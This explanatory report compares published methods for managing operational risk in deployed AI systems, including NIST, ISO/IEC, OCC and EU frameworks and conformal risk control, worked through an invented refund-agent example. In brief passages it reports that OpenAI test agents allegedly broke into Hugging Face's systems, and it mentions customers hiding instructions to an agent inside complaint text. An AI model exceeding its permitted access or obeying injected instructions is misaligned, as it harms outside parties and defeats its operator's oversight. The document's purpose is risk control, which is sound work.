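# Published methods for measuring and controlling risk in working AI systems

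## What operational risk means for an AI system

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, while an organisation does its ordinary work. Examples include a clerk paying the wrong supplier, a server failing and a thief copying a customer list. An AI system carries this risk as soon as it does work that someone relies on.

An organisation that runs an AI system can design its own controls or use a method that others have published and tested. The published methods include process standards, statistical procedures that use past cases to set a limit on errors, techniques for tracing how a system could cause harm, and practices for handling incidents. The companies that build the most capable AI models have also written their own risk frameworks. These approaches differ in what they produce and who can use them, and comparing them requires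 a common vocabulary and a shared example.

### The refund agent

This example and all its figures are invented. A retailer uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read a customer's account, pay money back to a card, and pass a request to a member of staff. It also writes the replies to customers. It handles 10,000 requests a month, and each one ends in either a payment or a hand-over to a person, so only a person can refuse a refund. The retailer rents the agent's model from a developer and wrote only the instructions and the connections to its own order and payment systems.

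The retailer is concerned about three kinds of loss. The agent may refund someone who has no right to a refund, or refund the wrong amount. It may leak customer data, for instance by putting one customer's address into a reply to another. Or the service may stall, because the agent is down or has passed more requests to the staff than they can answer.

Even a stall, which looks like the mildest of these, can lead to fines under a new California law. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the law requires companies with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a human, or schedule a return call, within 15 minutes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets fines of up to $5,000 per violation. If the retailer is that large and fails to do either for 40 Californian customers in one afternoon, the fines could reach $200,000,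 assuming each customer counts as a violation.

### Risk, hazard, control

A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), combines the same two quantities. It also splits the probability into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a wrong refund, exposure is the number of doubtful requests that reach the agent, the event is the payment, and the chance of limiting the harm depends on whether the retailer can recall the money before it settles.

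A hazard is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm. If the agent can open any customer's account but needs only the account of the person writing in, that extra access is a hazard even when nothing leaks. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a limit, a check or a shutdown. Restricting the agent to one account at a time would be a control.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Say that without controls the agent would pay 50 wrong refunds a month at an average of $60, a loss of $3,000. If an automatic second check stops 30 of them, the other 20 leave a residual loss of $1,200 a month. The retailer compares this loss with its risk tolerance, the stated level of risk above which it must act. If its tolerance is $2,000 a month, it does not have to act.

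ISO/IEC define tolerable risk a little differently, as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", rather than the level a company can withstand. The difference matters most for leaks, since a retailer might easily survive a leak that its customers would never have accepted.

Leaks also show why a single tolerance in dollars per month is not enough. If the retailer expects one leak in five years at a cost of $600,000, the average loss is $10,000 a month, more than three times the uncontrolled loss from wrong refunds. Yet 59 months out of 60 would have no loss from leaks. A monthly count of wrong refunds can serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity that an organisation uses as a sign of the level of risk. A monthly count of leaks is nearly useless for that purpose, and the retailer would learn much more from counting how often the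 agent opens an account other than the writer's.

### The regulators' definition and its four sources

This section's opening definition of operational risk paraphrases *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors. In the guidelines, the loss results from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". None of these four sources is specific to banks, and each can affect the refund agent.

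A process fails, for example, when the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody has the job of updating the agent's instructions. The agent keeps paying refunds under the old rule. A better model would make the same mistake, because the error comes from the instructions and not the model.

People fail, for example, when the employee who reviews the cases the agent hands over has 300 in the queue and starts approving them unread. The retailer believes a person is checking these cases, but the review no longer stops wrong refunds.

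System failures include the model errors that most people imagine when they think of AI risk, such as misreading an order with two similar items and refunding the more expensive one. They also include more mundane faults, such as a payment tool that times out after sending the money, which may lead the agent to try again and pay twice.

A real example of an outside event occurred when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack, which allegedly involved 700 agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The attack was an outside event for Hugging Face, but a failure of systems and processes for OpenAI. The label therefore depends on whose loss is being counted, and it indicates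 who can fix the cause. The refund agent's nearest equivalent is a customer who hides instructions to the agent in the text of a complaint. This attack also comes from outside, but the retailer can fix only its own system, which obeys the instructions.

The Basel Committee's definition of operational risk includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. *Definitions and application* (2023) specifies that legal risk covers fines, penalties and private settlements. The retailer would therefore count the California fines, but not the loss of customers who leave after reading about a leak. Because the definition centres on the organisation's own losses, it reflects harm to the people whose addresses leak only through the fines and settlements the retailer pays. A company that managed only this kind of risk could neglect harms that nobody makes it pay for. ISO/IEC start with damage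 to people, property or the environment, and a deployer of an AI system needs to consider this damage as well as its own losses.

### Five stages of risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lays out five stages for managing risk, whose structure comes from international standards. The paper covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, but the stages apply equally well to a refund agent.

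The first step is planning, in which the organisation fixes the scope (which system, for what use, with what foreseeable misuse), sets objectives, and decides how much risk it will accept. Older industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance, such as skill at cyberattacks, that trigger safeguards. A capability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out how likely the harm is in a given setting. The retailer can set its tolerance more directly than the developers can, in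 actual losses, because it can count refunds and price them.

In the second stage, identification, the organisation looks for the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences and the controls already in place, and usually records them in a risk register. One old technique is to apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended operation. For example, the agent should refund the price of a returned item, but it might refund nothing, too much or too little. Underpayment is easy to miss because it doesn't appear among the retailer's losses if the customer doesn't complain.

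Analysis means estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. Ziosi and colleagues caution that capability tests alone cannot express risk, and that there is little guidance on how to use their results to estimate it. If the developer advertises a score of 97% on customer-service tasks (again an illustrative figure), the retailer still does not know how many of its 10,000 requests will end in a wrong refund, or what those refunds will cost. A numerical score can also hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, so it is not always better than a description in words.

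Evaluation compares the risk estimate with the criteria set during planning, and ends in a decision to accept the risk or reduce it. Combining several risks into one judgment about the system is hard. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable, and some established practice allows a reduction in one risk to offset another. Such an offset looks hard to defend for the refund agent, because the retailer would save money from fewer wrong refunds while its customers would suffer the harm from leaks.

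The fifth stage is mitigation, which lowers the risk until it meets the criteria. ISO/IEC rank safe design first because it is likely to keep working, guards second because they can fail or people can get round them, and information for users last because users may ignore it. For leaks, the safe design is a look-up tool that returns only the logged-in customer's account. A filter that scans outgoing replies for other people's addresses is a guard, and a memo asking staff to watch for leaks is information. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk can create another. If the retailer sends every request above $50 to a person, wrong refunds will fall, but if that means 4,000 hand-overs a month, the queue may stall. The organisation therefore has to reassess the risk after each change.

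Ziosi and colleagues leave monitoring out of the five stages to keep their scope manageable, treating it as an activity that runs through all of them. Monitoring is much of the daily work for a system already in use, because customers, fraudsters and the model itself all change after launch. The Basel Committee covers it in its guidelines, which describe metrics that banks track against agreed limits for early warning. The Committee also suggests that a bank compare its actual losses with its earlier assessments, which is an easy way to test whether those assessments were sound.

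### General methods and bespoke controls

The stages define what kind of work to do, but not how to do it. An organisation can carry them out with general methods, which are published procedures that people other than their authors can apply to other systems, or with bespoke controls, which are controls or rules it designs for its own systems.

Suppose the retailer decides that the agent may never refund more than $200 without a person's approval. That is a bespoke control, and it may work well. Another shop could copy the limit, but the evidence for it would not carry over, because $200 suits this retailer's prices, customers and fraud. A procedure for finding the limit would be general. A shop would collect past refunds that staff have marked right or wrong, state the loss it can tolerate, and compute the highest limit that keeps losses below that level. The other shop might run the same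 procedure and arrive at $85.

The distinction matters to a company that deploys a model it did not build. The model's developer has its own controls, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and are less systematic about the setting in which a model works. A model can pass every test of such capabilities and still pay wrong refunds, because that failure arises from how the model interacts with the retailer's instructions and order records. The retailer also cannot simply repeat the developer's tests on its own system, because it usually sees only the model's outputs, and studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggest that output-only testing misses risks.

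Renting the model does not transfer the responsibility to its provider either. The Basel Committee holds a bank's board and senior management responsible for understanding the risks of outsourcing. It expects banks to check the provider before signing a contract, divide duties clearly in the contract, and have contingency plans. These guidelines do not bind a retailer, but it has the same problem with less help. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list an AI system's dependencies or to say who is responsible for the connections between them. The retailer needs a method it can apply with its own logs, its own past refunds and a contract.

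A published method is not necessarily usable in practice. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that current approaches to assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or tied to one field, without thorough testing in different kinds of organisation.

### Five questions for any method

A company choosing among methods can put the same five questions to each of them.

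1. What does it output? A checklist, a probability, a sum of money and a list of dangerous actions support different decisions.
2. What data does it need? The retailer has plenty of past refunds and, with luck, no past leaks.
3. What does it assume? A limit computed from last year's requests presumes that next year's will resemble them.
4. What action does it trigger? An estimate that changes nothing the agent or the staff do is not yet a control.
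5. Can an outsider repeat it? Someone with the published procedure and suitable data should be able to run it without the authors' help or private access to the model.

The $200 limit shows how the questions work. It gives a yes or no on each payment, needs only the amount, and triggers a clear action, which is to send the request to a person. But it rests on the assumption that the dangerous refunds are the large ones, so a thief who files forty claims of $190 will get past it every time. An outsider also can't repeat the method used to choose $200 unless the retailer wrote it down.

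## Process frameworks from NIST, ISO and the US bank supervisor

A process framework is a published description of the work an organisation should do to manage risk, such as assigning responsibility for a system, recording its purpose and deciding when to switch it off. Almost any organisation can do this work for almost any system, so these frameworks are the most general of the published methods. A company in the United States is most likely to encounter the frameworks from ISO and the IEC and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in autumn 2026.

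### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), or AI RMF 1.0, is voluntary and covers AI systems in every sector. It defines risk much as ISO/IEC do. Its core has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories describe, in a sentence or two, a result the organisation should achieve. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), they are not a checklist, nor necessarily steps to follow in order.

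Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. Govern's first category calls for risk policies and practices that are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". For the retailer, that could mean naming the person who updates the refund agent's instructions whenever the return period changes, a job that nobody had in the earlier example. NIST leaves the retailer to decide what counts as effective, such as whether the update must happen within an hour or a week, and who checks that it happened. The subcategory GOVERN 6.2 covers failures in AI systems that come from other companies, so the retailer would write down what its staff will do when the rented model is down.

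In Map, an organisation describes the system and its setting, including its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people it could harm. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation also determines and documents its risk tolerance. The retailer can do this by writing down a limit of either $2,000 or $200,000 a month for wrong refunds. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because tolerance depends on how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to meet its objectives.

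Measure is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for its most significant risks first and records any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.3, it demonstrates the system's performance under conditions similar to those in which the system will work. The developer's advertised score of 97% on customer-service tasks would not be enough, because the developer did not test the agent with this retailer's orders, rules and tools. But NIST does not specify how many cases the retailer should test or what error rate is low enough.

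NIST says measurement is hard partly because many AI systems are opaque and because a human baseline to compare them with is lacking. If the retailer's clerks used to pay 40 wrong refunds on the same 10,000 requests (an illustrative figure, like all those in this example), the agent's 50 would look only slightly worse. But few companies counted their clerks' mistakes that carefully. Even if they had, the two numbers would not be quite comparable, because clerks tend to make scattered mistakes, while an agent that misreads one kind of order may misread every order of that kind.

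Under Manage, the organisation uses the results to decide whether to go ahead with the system at all, and then whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. MANAGE 2.4 requires a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. The retailer would have to decide who can turn off the payment tool on a Saturday night. At 10,000 requests a month, about 14 arrive every hour, so a ten-hour shutdown would leave staff with about 140 requests on Sunday morning.

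NIST publishes profiles, which select and adapt the framework's actions for one technology or sector. A 2024 profile for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, lists twelve risks, including confabulation, in which a model states something false with confidence, and harm to data privacy. Both matter to an agent that writes to customers. In April 2026 NIST announced, on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its examples are more concrete than anything in the framework's general text. In one, the operators of a plant-monitoring system watch for conditions outside the range in which they have verified it. A retailer could write the same kind of rule for its agent, for example by sending all requests about a new product line to staff until it has tested the agent on them.

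### The renaming of AI and the draft of version 2.0

NIST's next version has a different name because of an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October.

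The change applies to new official communications and documents, and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Under the order, SI includes everything that US law already defines as AI. The refund agent is therefore SI in the federal sense, although researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which may follow.

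Wiley also points out that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. For the retailer this is mostly a nuisance, because its contract with the model's developer may use the term "AI" while federal guidance uses "SI", and somebody has to confirm that both cover the same agent. That check will matter more if Congress later adopts a definition with a different scope.

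On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The new title follows the executive order. The announcement's artwork still shows the four headings govern, map, measure and manage, so a company that has organised its work under them should not have to start again.

Some pressure to change the framework's substance came earlier, when the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction applies most directly to the third category of the govern function in version 1.0, which gives priority to diversity and inclusion in managing AI risk. It has little bearing on how a company would limit wrong refunds, but it could matter more if the agent treated groups of customers differently, for instance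 by handing over most requests in imperfect English. A retailer may not look for such differences if its guidance no longer draws attention to them. Version 1.0 remains the completed version until NIST finishes the new one.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the European standard

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, but not against the NIST framework. The ISO standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. To meet them, the retailer would define which of its AI systems are in scope, have top management adopt an AI policy, and set criteria for which risks are acceptable. It would then assess its risks, choose how to treat them, and compare its choices with 38 controls listed in an annex. The retailer may leave out a control, but it must give its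 reason in a statement of applicability. It must then carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct the failures they uncover.

The standard also requires an assessment of how the system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. This partly fills the gap left by the Basel Committee's definition of operational risk, because an underpaid refund belongs in the impact assessment even if it costs the retailer nothing.

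An independent auditor who certifies the retailer checks whether it runs its management system as the standard requires. The standard sets no maximum rate of wrong refunds, so the retailer could go on paying 50 a month and keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the loss, accepted it under its own criteria and kept reviewing it. A certificate covers only the scope that its holder chose. One held by the developer of the rented model would give some evidence of how the developer manages its own work, but none about the retailer's instructions or payment tool.

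ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance instead of requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, to AI. Its process is close to the five stages described by Ziosi and colleagues, with monitoring and record-keeping added. The standard also lists sources of risk typical of AI, such as a high level of automation or a lack of transparency, and shows where each activity belongs in a system's life cycle. A company could use it to do the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but would still need its own way to estimate how often the agent pays the wrong person.

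Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit, to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds, but it requires providers to choose some, which NIST and ISO/IEC do not.

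CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been writing a risk-management standard, prEN 18228, to turn Article 9 into practical steps. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards meant to support the Act were behind schedule. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give providers this presumption.

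Handling refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a retailer that sold to Europeans could use the method without having to prove that it had. The EU's Code of Practice does not apply to the retailer either, because the code is for developers of general-purpose models.

### The bank examiners' framework

In 2011, long before generative AI, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued guidance on model risk, which they described as the harm that can follow when people base decisions on wrong or misused model outputs. They asked banks to have each model challenged by competent people who did not build it, to monitor the model in use, and to compare its forecasts with what happened. The last check suits a credit model. If the model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can later compare that figure with the actual default rate. The check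 is harder to apply to an agent that reads a complaint, looks up an order, makes a payment and writes a reply, because there is no single forecast to compare with an outcome.

The model risk principles in the OCC's Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, while the examiners' framework of autumn 2026 mainly covers generative and agentic AI. If a bank ran the refund agent in the same process as a conventional model that scores each claim for fraud, the two would come under different documents, although an error in either could cause the same wrong payment.

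The new framework guides examiners' judgment and does not give banks a list of duties. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two.

| Pillar | Components | An application to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The agent may pay refunds but may not change a customer's address |
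| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The company estimates the damage from a wrong payment, a leak and a stall |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | The look-up tool returns only one customer's account |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named manager receives the monthly count of wrong refunds |
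| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can take over the queue if the agent fails |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Someone outside the refund team tests the agent and reviews the developer's contract |

The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk. This is because AI introduces or changes risks in categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The approach has merit. A wrong refund costs $60 whether a clerk or an AI agent paid it, and if AI losses had their own limit, a manager could stay within both that limit and the existing one while the total loss exceeded what the company could accept.

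Its weakness is that losses in different categories can have the same cause. If the retailer used one rented model for refunds, fraud checks and replies to legal complaints, and the developer released a faulty update, the wrong refunds, missed fraud and late legal replies would appear in three different reports, each perhaps within its limit. The OCC suggests that its framework may help banks find the ways AI affects several kinds of risk, but does not require them to add up the results. A company with many systems on one model would benefit from keeping at least a list of them, even without a separate risk category.

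#### Choosing a tier for the refund agent

The intensity of the controls depends on a system's tier. The OCC suggests basing the tier on the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how much human oversight there is. Because technical sophistication is not a criterion, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may rank above an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

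The retailer can use these criteria to rate its refund agent low, medium or high. The agent cannot be low, because it sends out money without prior approval and people see only the cases it hands over. Whether it is medium or high depends on the worst thing it could do. As first described, the agent can open any customer's account and make payments of any size. One successful attack could expose the whole customer list, so it belongs in the high tier. With the single-account look-up tool and the $200 limit, the worst outcomes are much smaller, and medium is a reasonable choice.

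A high tier could be expensive. If the retailer responded by having staff approve every payment, at two minutes each, up to 10,000 payments a month would take up to about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Those employees might also start approving cases without reading them.

The criteria are also partly circular, because human oversight helps determine the tier and is one of the controls that a high tier may call for. A company that adds reviewers could move the agent down a tier, conclude that the lower tier needs fewer reviewers, and remove them. To avoid this, the retailer should record which controls its classification relies on and reclassify the agent before weakening any of them.

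### Organising work and measuring risk

Critics can fairly object that all these frameworks organise the work of managing risk without measuring the risk. Suppose the retailer checks 50 of the refund agent's 10,000 requests for the month, finds no wrong refund, and files the result under the measure function. Even if the agent were paying 50 wrong refunds a month, or one in 200 requests, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 78% of the time. The retailer would have a documented metric, a responsible manager and a reassuring report, but almost no evidence that losses were within its tolerance.

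In October, NIST published *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide to combining the risk registers of an organisation's individual systems and units into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. AI is among the technologies it covers. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks.

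That would help the retailer weigh leaks against wrong refunds if it could estimate both. Its figure of $10,000 a month for leaks is based on one leak every five years. If the true frequency is one in 20 years, the figure falls to $2,500. The retailer could enter either number in its register, and an executive reading the enterprise profile could not tell whether it came from data or a guess.

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that only process can be general across uses. A tolerance of 20 wrong refunds a month is irrelevant to a hospital, and an error rate that is acceptable to a shop might be unacceptable in a system that recommends drug doses. NIST intended its framework for organisations of every size and sector, so it could hardly have included such numbers. Industries that do have numerical limits, such as aviation, have agreed on which failure to count and on a unit of exposure,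 such as the flight hour, but AI users in general have no equivalent unit.

The reply accounts for the lack of a universal threshold in a general framework, but not for the lack of a procedure for finding one. A hospital could compute a limit from its own past cases, as a shop can, using a different measure of harm. Article 9 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers to set thresholds before they test, and the frameworks could call for the same without specifying a number. They could also call for every organisation to report how many cases an estimate is based on, which would have revealed the sample of 50.

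Still, some failures call for the work that process frameworks describe. With the outdated return period, a more precise error rate would have revealed the damage only after the payments had gone out, while a named person in charge of the instructions could have prevented it. The same applies to deciding who may switch off the payment tool. In these failures of process and people, the risk is often that nobody is responsible, and an organisation can find that out without statistics.

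It is an open question whether adopting a framework reduces incidents, because no study appears to have compared adopters' incident rates with those of similar organisations that did not adopt one. In 2023 NIST encouraged users to evaluate whether its framework had improved their risk management, and left developing ways to measure the framework's effectiveness to future work. Irigoyen and colleagues' point about untested methods also applies here.

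Comparing companies that adopt a framework with companies that do not could mislead in either direction. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt a framework, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. Adopters may also start to record incidents they used to miss, which would make it look harmful. A retail chain with many separate refund teams could run a fairer test by introducing the framework in some teams a few months before the others, in random order. It would then compare the teams on a measure that does not depend on their own records, such as the number of wrong payments an outside auditor finds in a random sample of refunds.

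## Conformal risk control, a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control sets the kind of limit that process frameworks leave each organisation to choose. An organisation supplies past cases and a tolerated level of loss, and the procedure calculates a threshold that determines whether the AI system acts alone or abstains, which means declining to act and passing the case on. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the expected loss on the next case is then no higher than the tolerated level, however good or bad the underlying model is. Their method extends conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s.

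### The rule and a worked example

The method starts with a score for each case. For the refund agent, this could be a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the customer is to be owed the money. The agent pays when the score is above a threshold, λ (lambda), and otherwise hands the request to a person. Raising λ makes the system more cautious, and at λ = 1 every request goes to a person.

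The score can also be computed from a model's answers, with only ordinary access to its interface. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a model the same question several times and ranks the answers by how often they appear.

The next step is to choose a loss function, which gives each outcome a number for how bad it is. Here the loss is 1 if the agent pays a wrong refund unaided and 0 otherwise. The method requires that the loss have a maximum, B, which is 1 in this case, and that it never rise as λ rises. This loss meets the second requirement because a higher threshold can only remove refunds from those the agent pays unaided.

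The retailer then needs a calibration set of n labelled past cases that nobody used to build the score. To create it, the retailer runs the agent on old requests without letting it pay, and staff mark which proposed refunds are wrong. Having another AI model mark them would be cheaper but risky. In Mouzouni's tests, language models that judged answers in a single call approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect ones.

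Finally, the retailer picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

(n/(n+1)) × average loss + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where the average is over the calibration set and α (alpha) is the tolerated average loss per case. If no threshold satisfies the condition, it uses the most cautious one.

Suppose the retailer is testing a cheaper model that makes more mistakes than its current one. The retailer has n = 999 labelled cases and sets α = 0.02. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 1,000 gives wrong payments + 1 ≤ 20, so the rule allows up to 19 wrong payments in calibration. The table shows invented results for five thresholds.

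| Threshold | Requests the agent pays | Wrong payments | (Wrong payments + 1)/1,000 | Wrong share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 940 | 34 | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| 0.70 | 860 | 26 | 0.027 | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 760 | 19 | 0.020 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 520 | 8 | 0.009 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.8% |

The rule selects 0.80. The agent would hand over 239 of the 999 requests, or about 2,400 of the 10,000 it receives each month.

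The 2% limit makes the arithmetic easy but is far too loose for this retailer. It permits 200 wrong refunds a month, which at $60 each cost $12,000, against a tolerance of $2,000. Staying within that tolerance means at most about 33 wrong refunds a month, or an α of one in 300. With 999 cases, the rule then allows only two errors, none of the five thresholds passes, and the cheaper model would have to hand over every case. With fewer than 299 cases, even a threshold with no errors would fail, because the term B/(n+1) alone would exceed α.

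The retailer could also measure the loss in dollars. Its tolerance of $2,000 a month is $0.20 per request. If the agent can never refund more than $200, B is $200, and with 999 cases B/(n+1) uses up the whole $0.20. With 9,999 cases it uses only $0.02, which leaves room for $1,800 of wrong payments in the calibration set. A larger B requires more cases, so the method suits frequent, small losses. For a leak that costs $600,000, the same tolerance would require three million labelled cases with no leaks, or 25 years of requests.

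### Exchangeability and the proof

The theorem depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the past and future cases would not change their joint probabilities. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy it, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes what remains. The retailer can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing its calibration cases at random from all recent requests. The requests that an earlier agent passed to staff already have labels, but if the retailer used only those, it would be calibrating on the hard cases. The assumption also fails when customers or fraudsters change their behaviour after calibration.

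The proof starts by adding the next request, whose outcome is not yet known, to the 999 calibration cases. If the retailer could see all 1,000 outcomes, it could find the ideal threshold, meaning the least cautious one with at most 20 wrong payments among them. Under exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being a wrong payment at the ideal threshold is at most 20 in 1,000.

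In reality the last outcome is missing, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, instead. Any threshold that passes with the worst value would also pass with the true one, so the rule never selects a less cautious threshold than the ideal one. Because extra caution cannot raise the loss, the expected loss at the selected threshold is also at most 2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that the method is not needlessly strict. If the cases are independent, the scores are finely graded and the retailer searches every threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is 1.8% here.

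The guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the method becomes less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that with random scores conformal prediction keeps its guarantee but produces useless sets. For the refund agent, random scores would remove right and wrong payments in equal proportion. Reducing errors from 34 to 19 would then mean cutting payments from 940 to about 525, compared with 760 using the scores in the table.

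The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all kinds of request. If one request in nine concerns electronics, an overall error rate of 2% could mean 10% for electronics and 1% for everything else. The retailer can calibrate each product group separately, but then it needs enough labelled cases in each.

The 2022 paper tested the method on four tasks in image recognition and question answering, using models that are now old. In one task, a model marked the pixels of gut polyps in medical images, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 0.10, measured the loss on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded 0.10. The guarantee allows this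 because it covers only the average. Random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but cannot show that a company's future cases will resemble its past ones.

### Bounding the risk with high probability

A guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets gives limited assurance to a retailer that has only one. If the true error rate at some threshold were exactly 2%, nearly half of all samples of 999 would contain 19 or fewer errors. A retailer whose sample happened to contain few errors could choose a threshold that is too low and keep using it for months.

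*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes an older method that adds a second number, δ (delta), the accepted probability that an unrepresentative calibration sample leads to a threshold whose true risk is above α. For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound, a value that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then picks the least cautious threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every more cautious threshold. The method needs a loss that never rises with caution, as conformal risk control does, and it assumes that the cases are independent.

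When the loss is either 0 or 1, the bound comes from the exact binomial distribution. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the retailer may accept at most 13 errors among its 999 cases. If the true error rate were 2%, about 6.5% of samples would have 13 errors or fewer. About 10.3% would have 14 or fewer, which is over the 10% limit set by δ. In the table, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the hand-overs double from 239 to 479.

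Whether the stronger guarantee is worth so much extra staff time depends on how the retailer will use it. A retailer that recalibrates every month with fresh cases can expect differences between the monthly samples to average out, but one that must show an auditor that this particular threshold is safe needs the high-probability guarantee.

### Errors among the refunds the agent pays

All these limits apply to wrong payments as a share of all requests, including those the agent hands over. Someone who checks only completed refunds would measure the share of payments that are wrong, which at the threshold of 0.80 is 19 out of 760, or 2.5%. An agent that paid only 100 of the 999 requests and got 19 of them wrong would still meet the 2% limit, although nearly one payment in five would be a mistake. The retailer can use the rate over all requests to work out its monthly losses, but it needs the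 share among payments to judge whether the agent's unaided decisions deserve trust.

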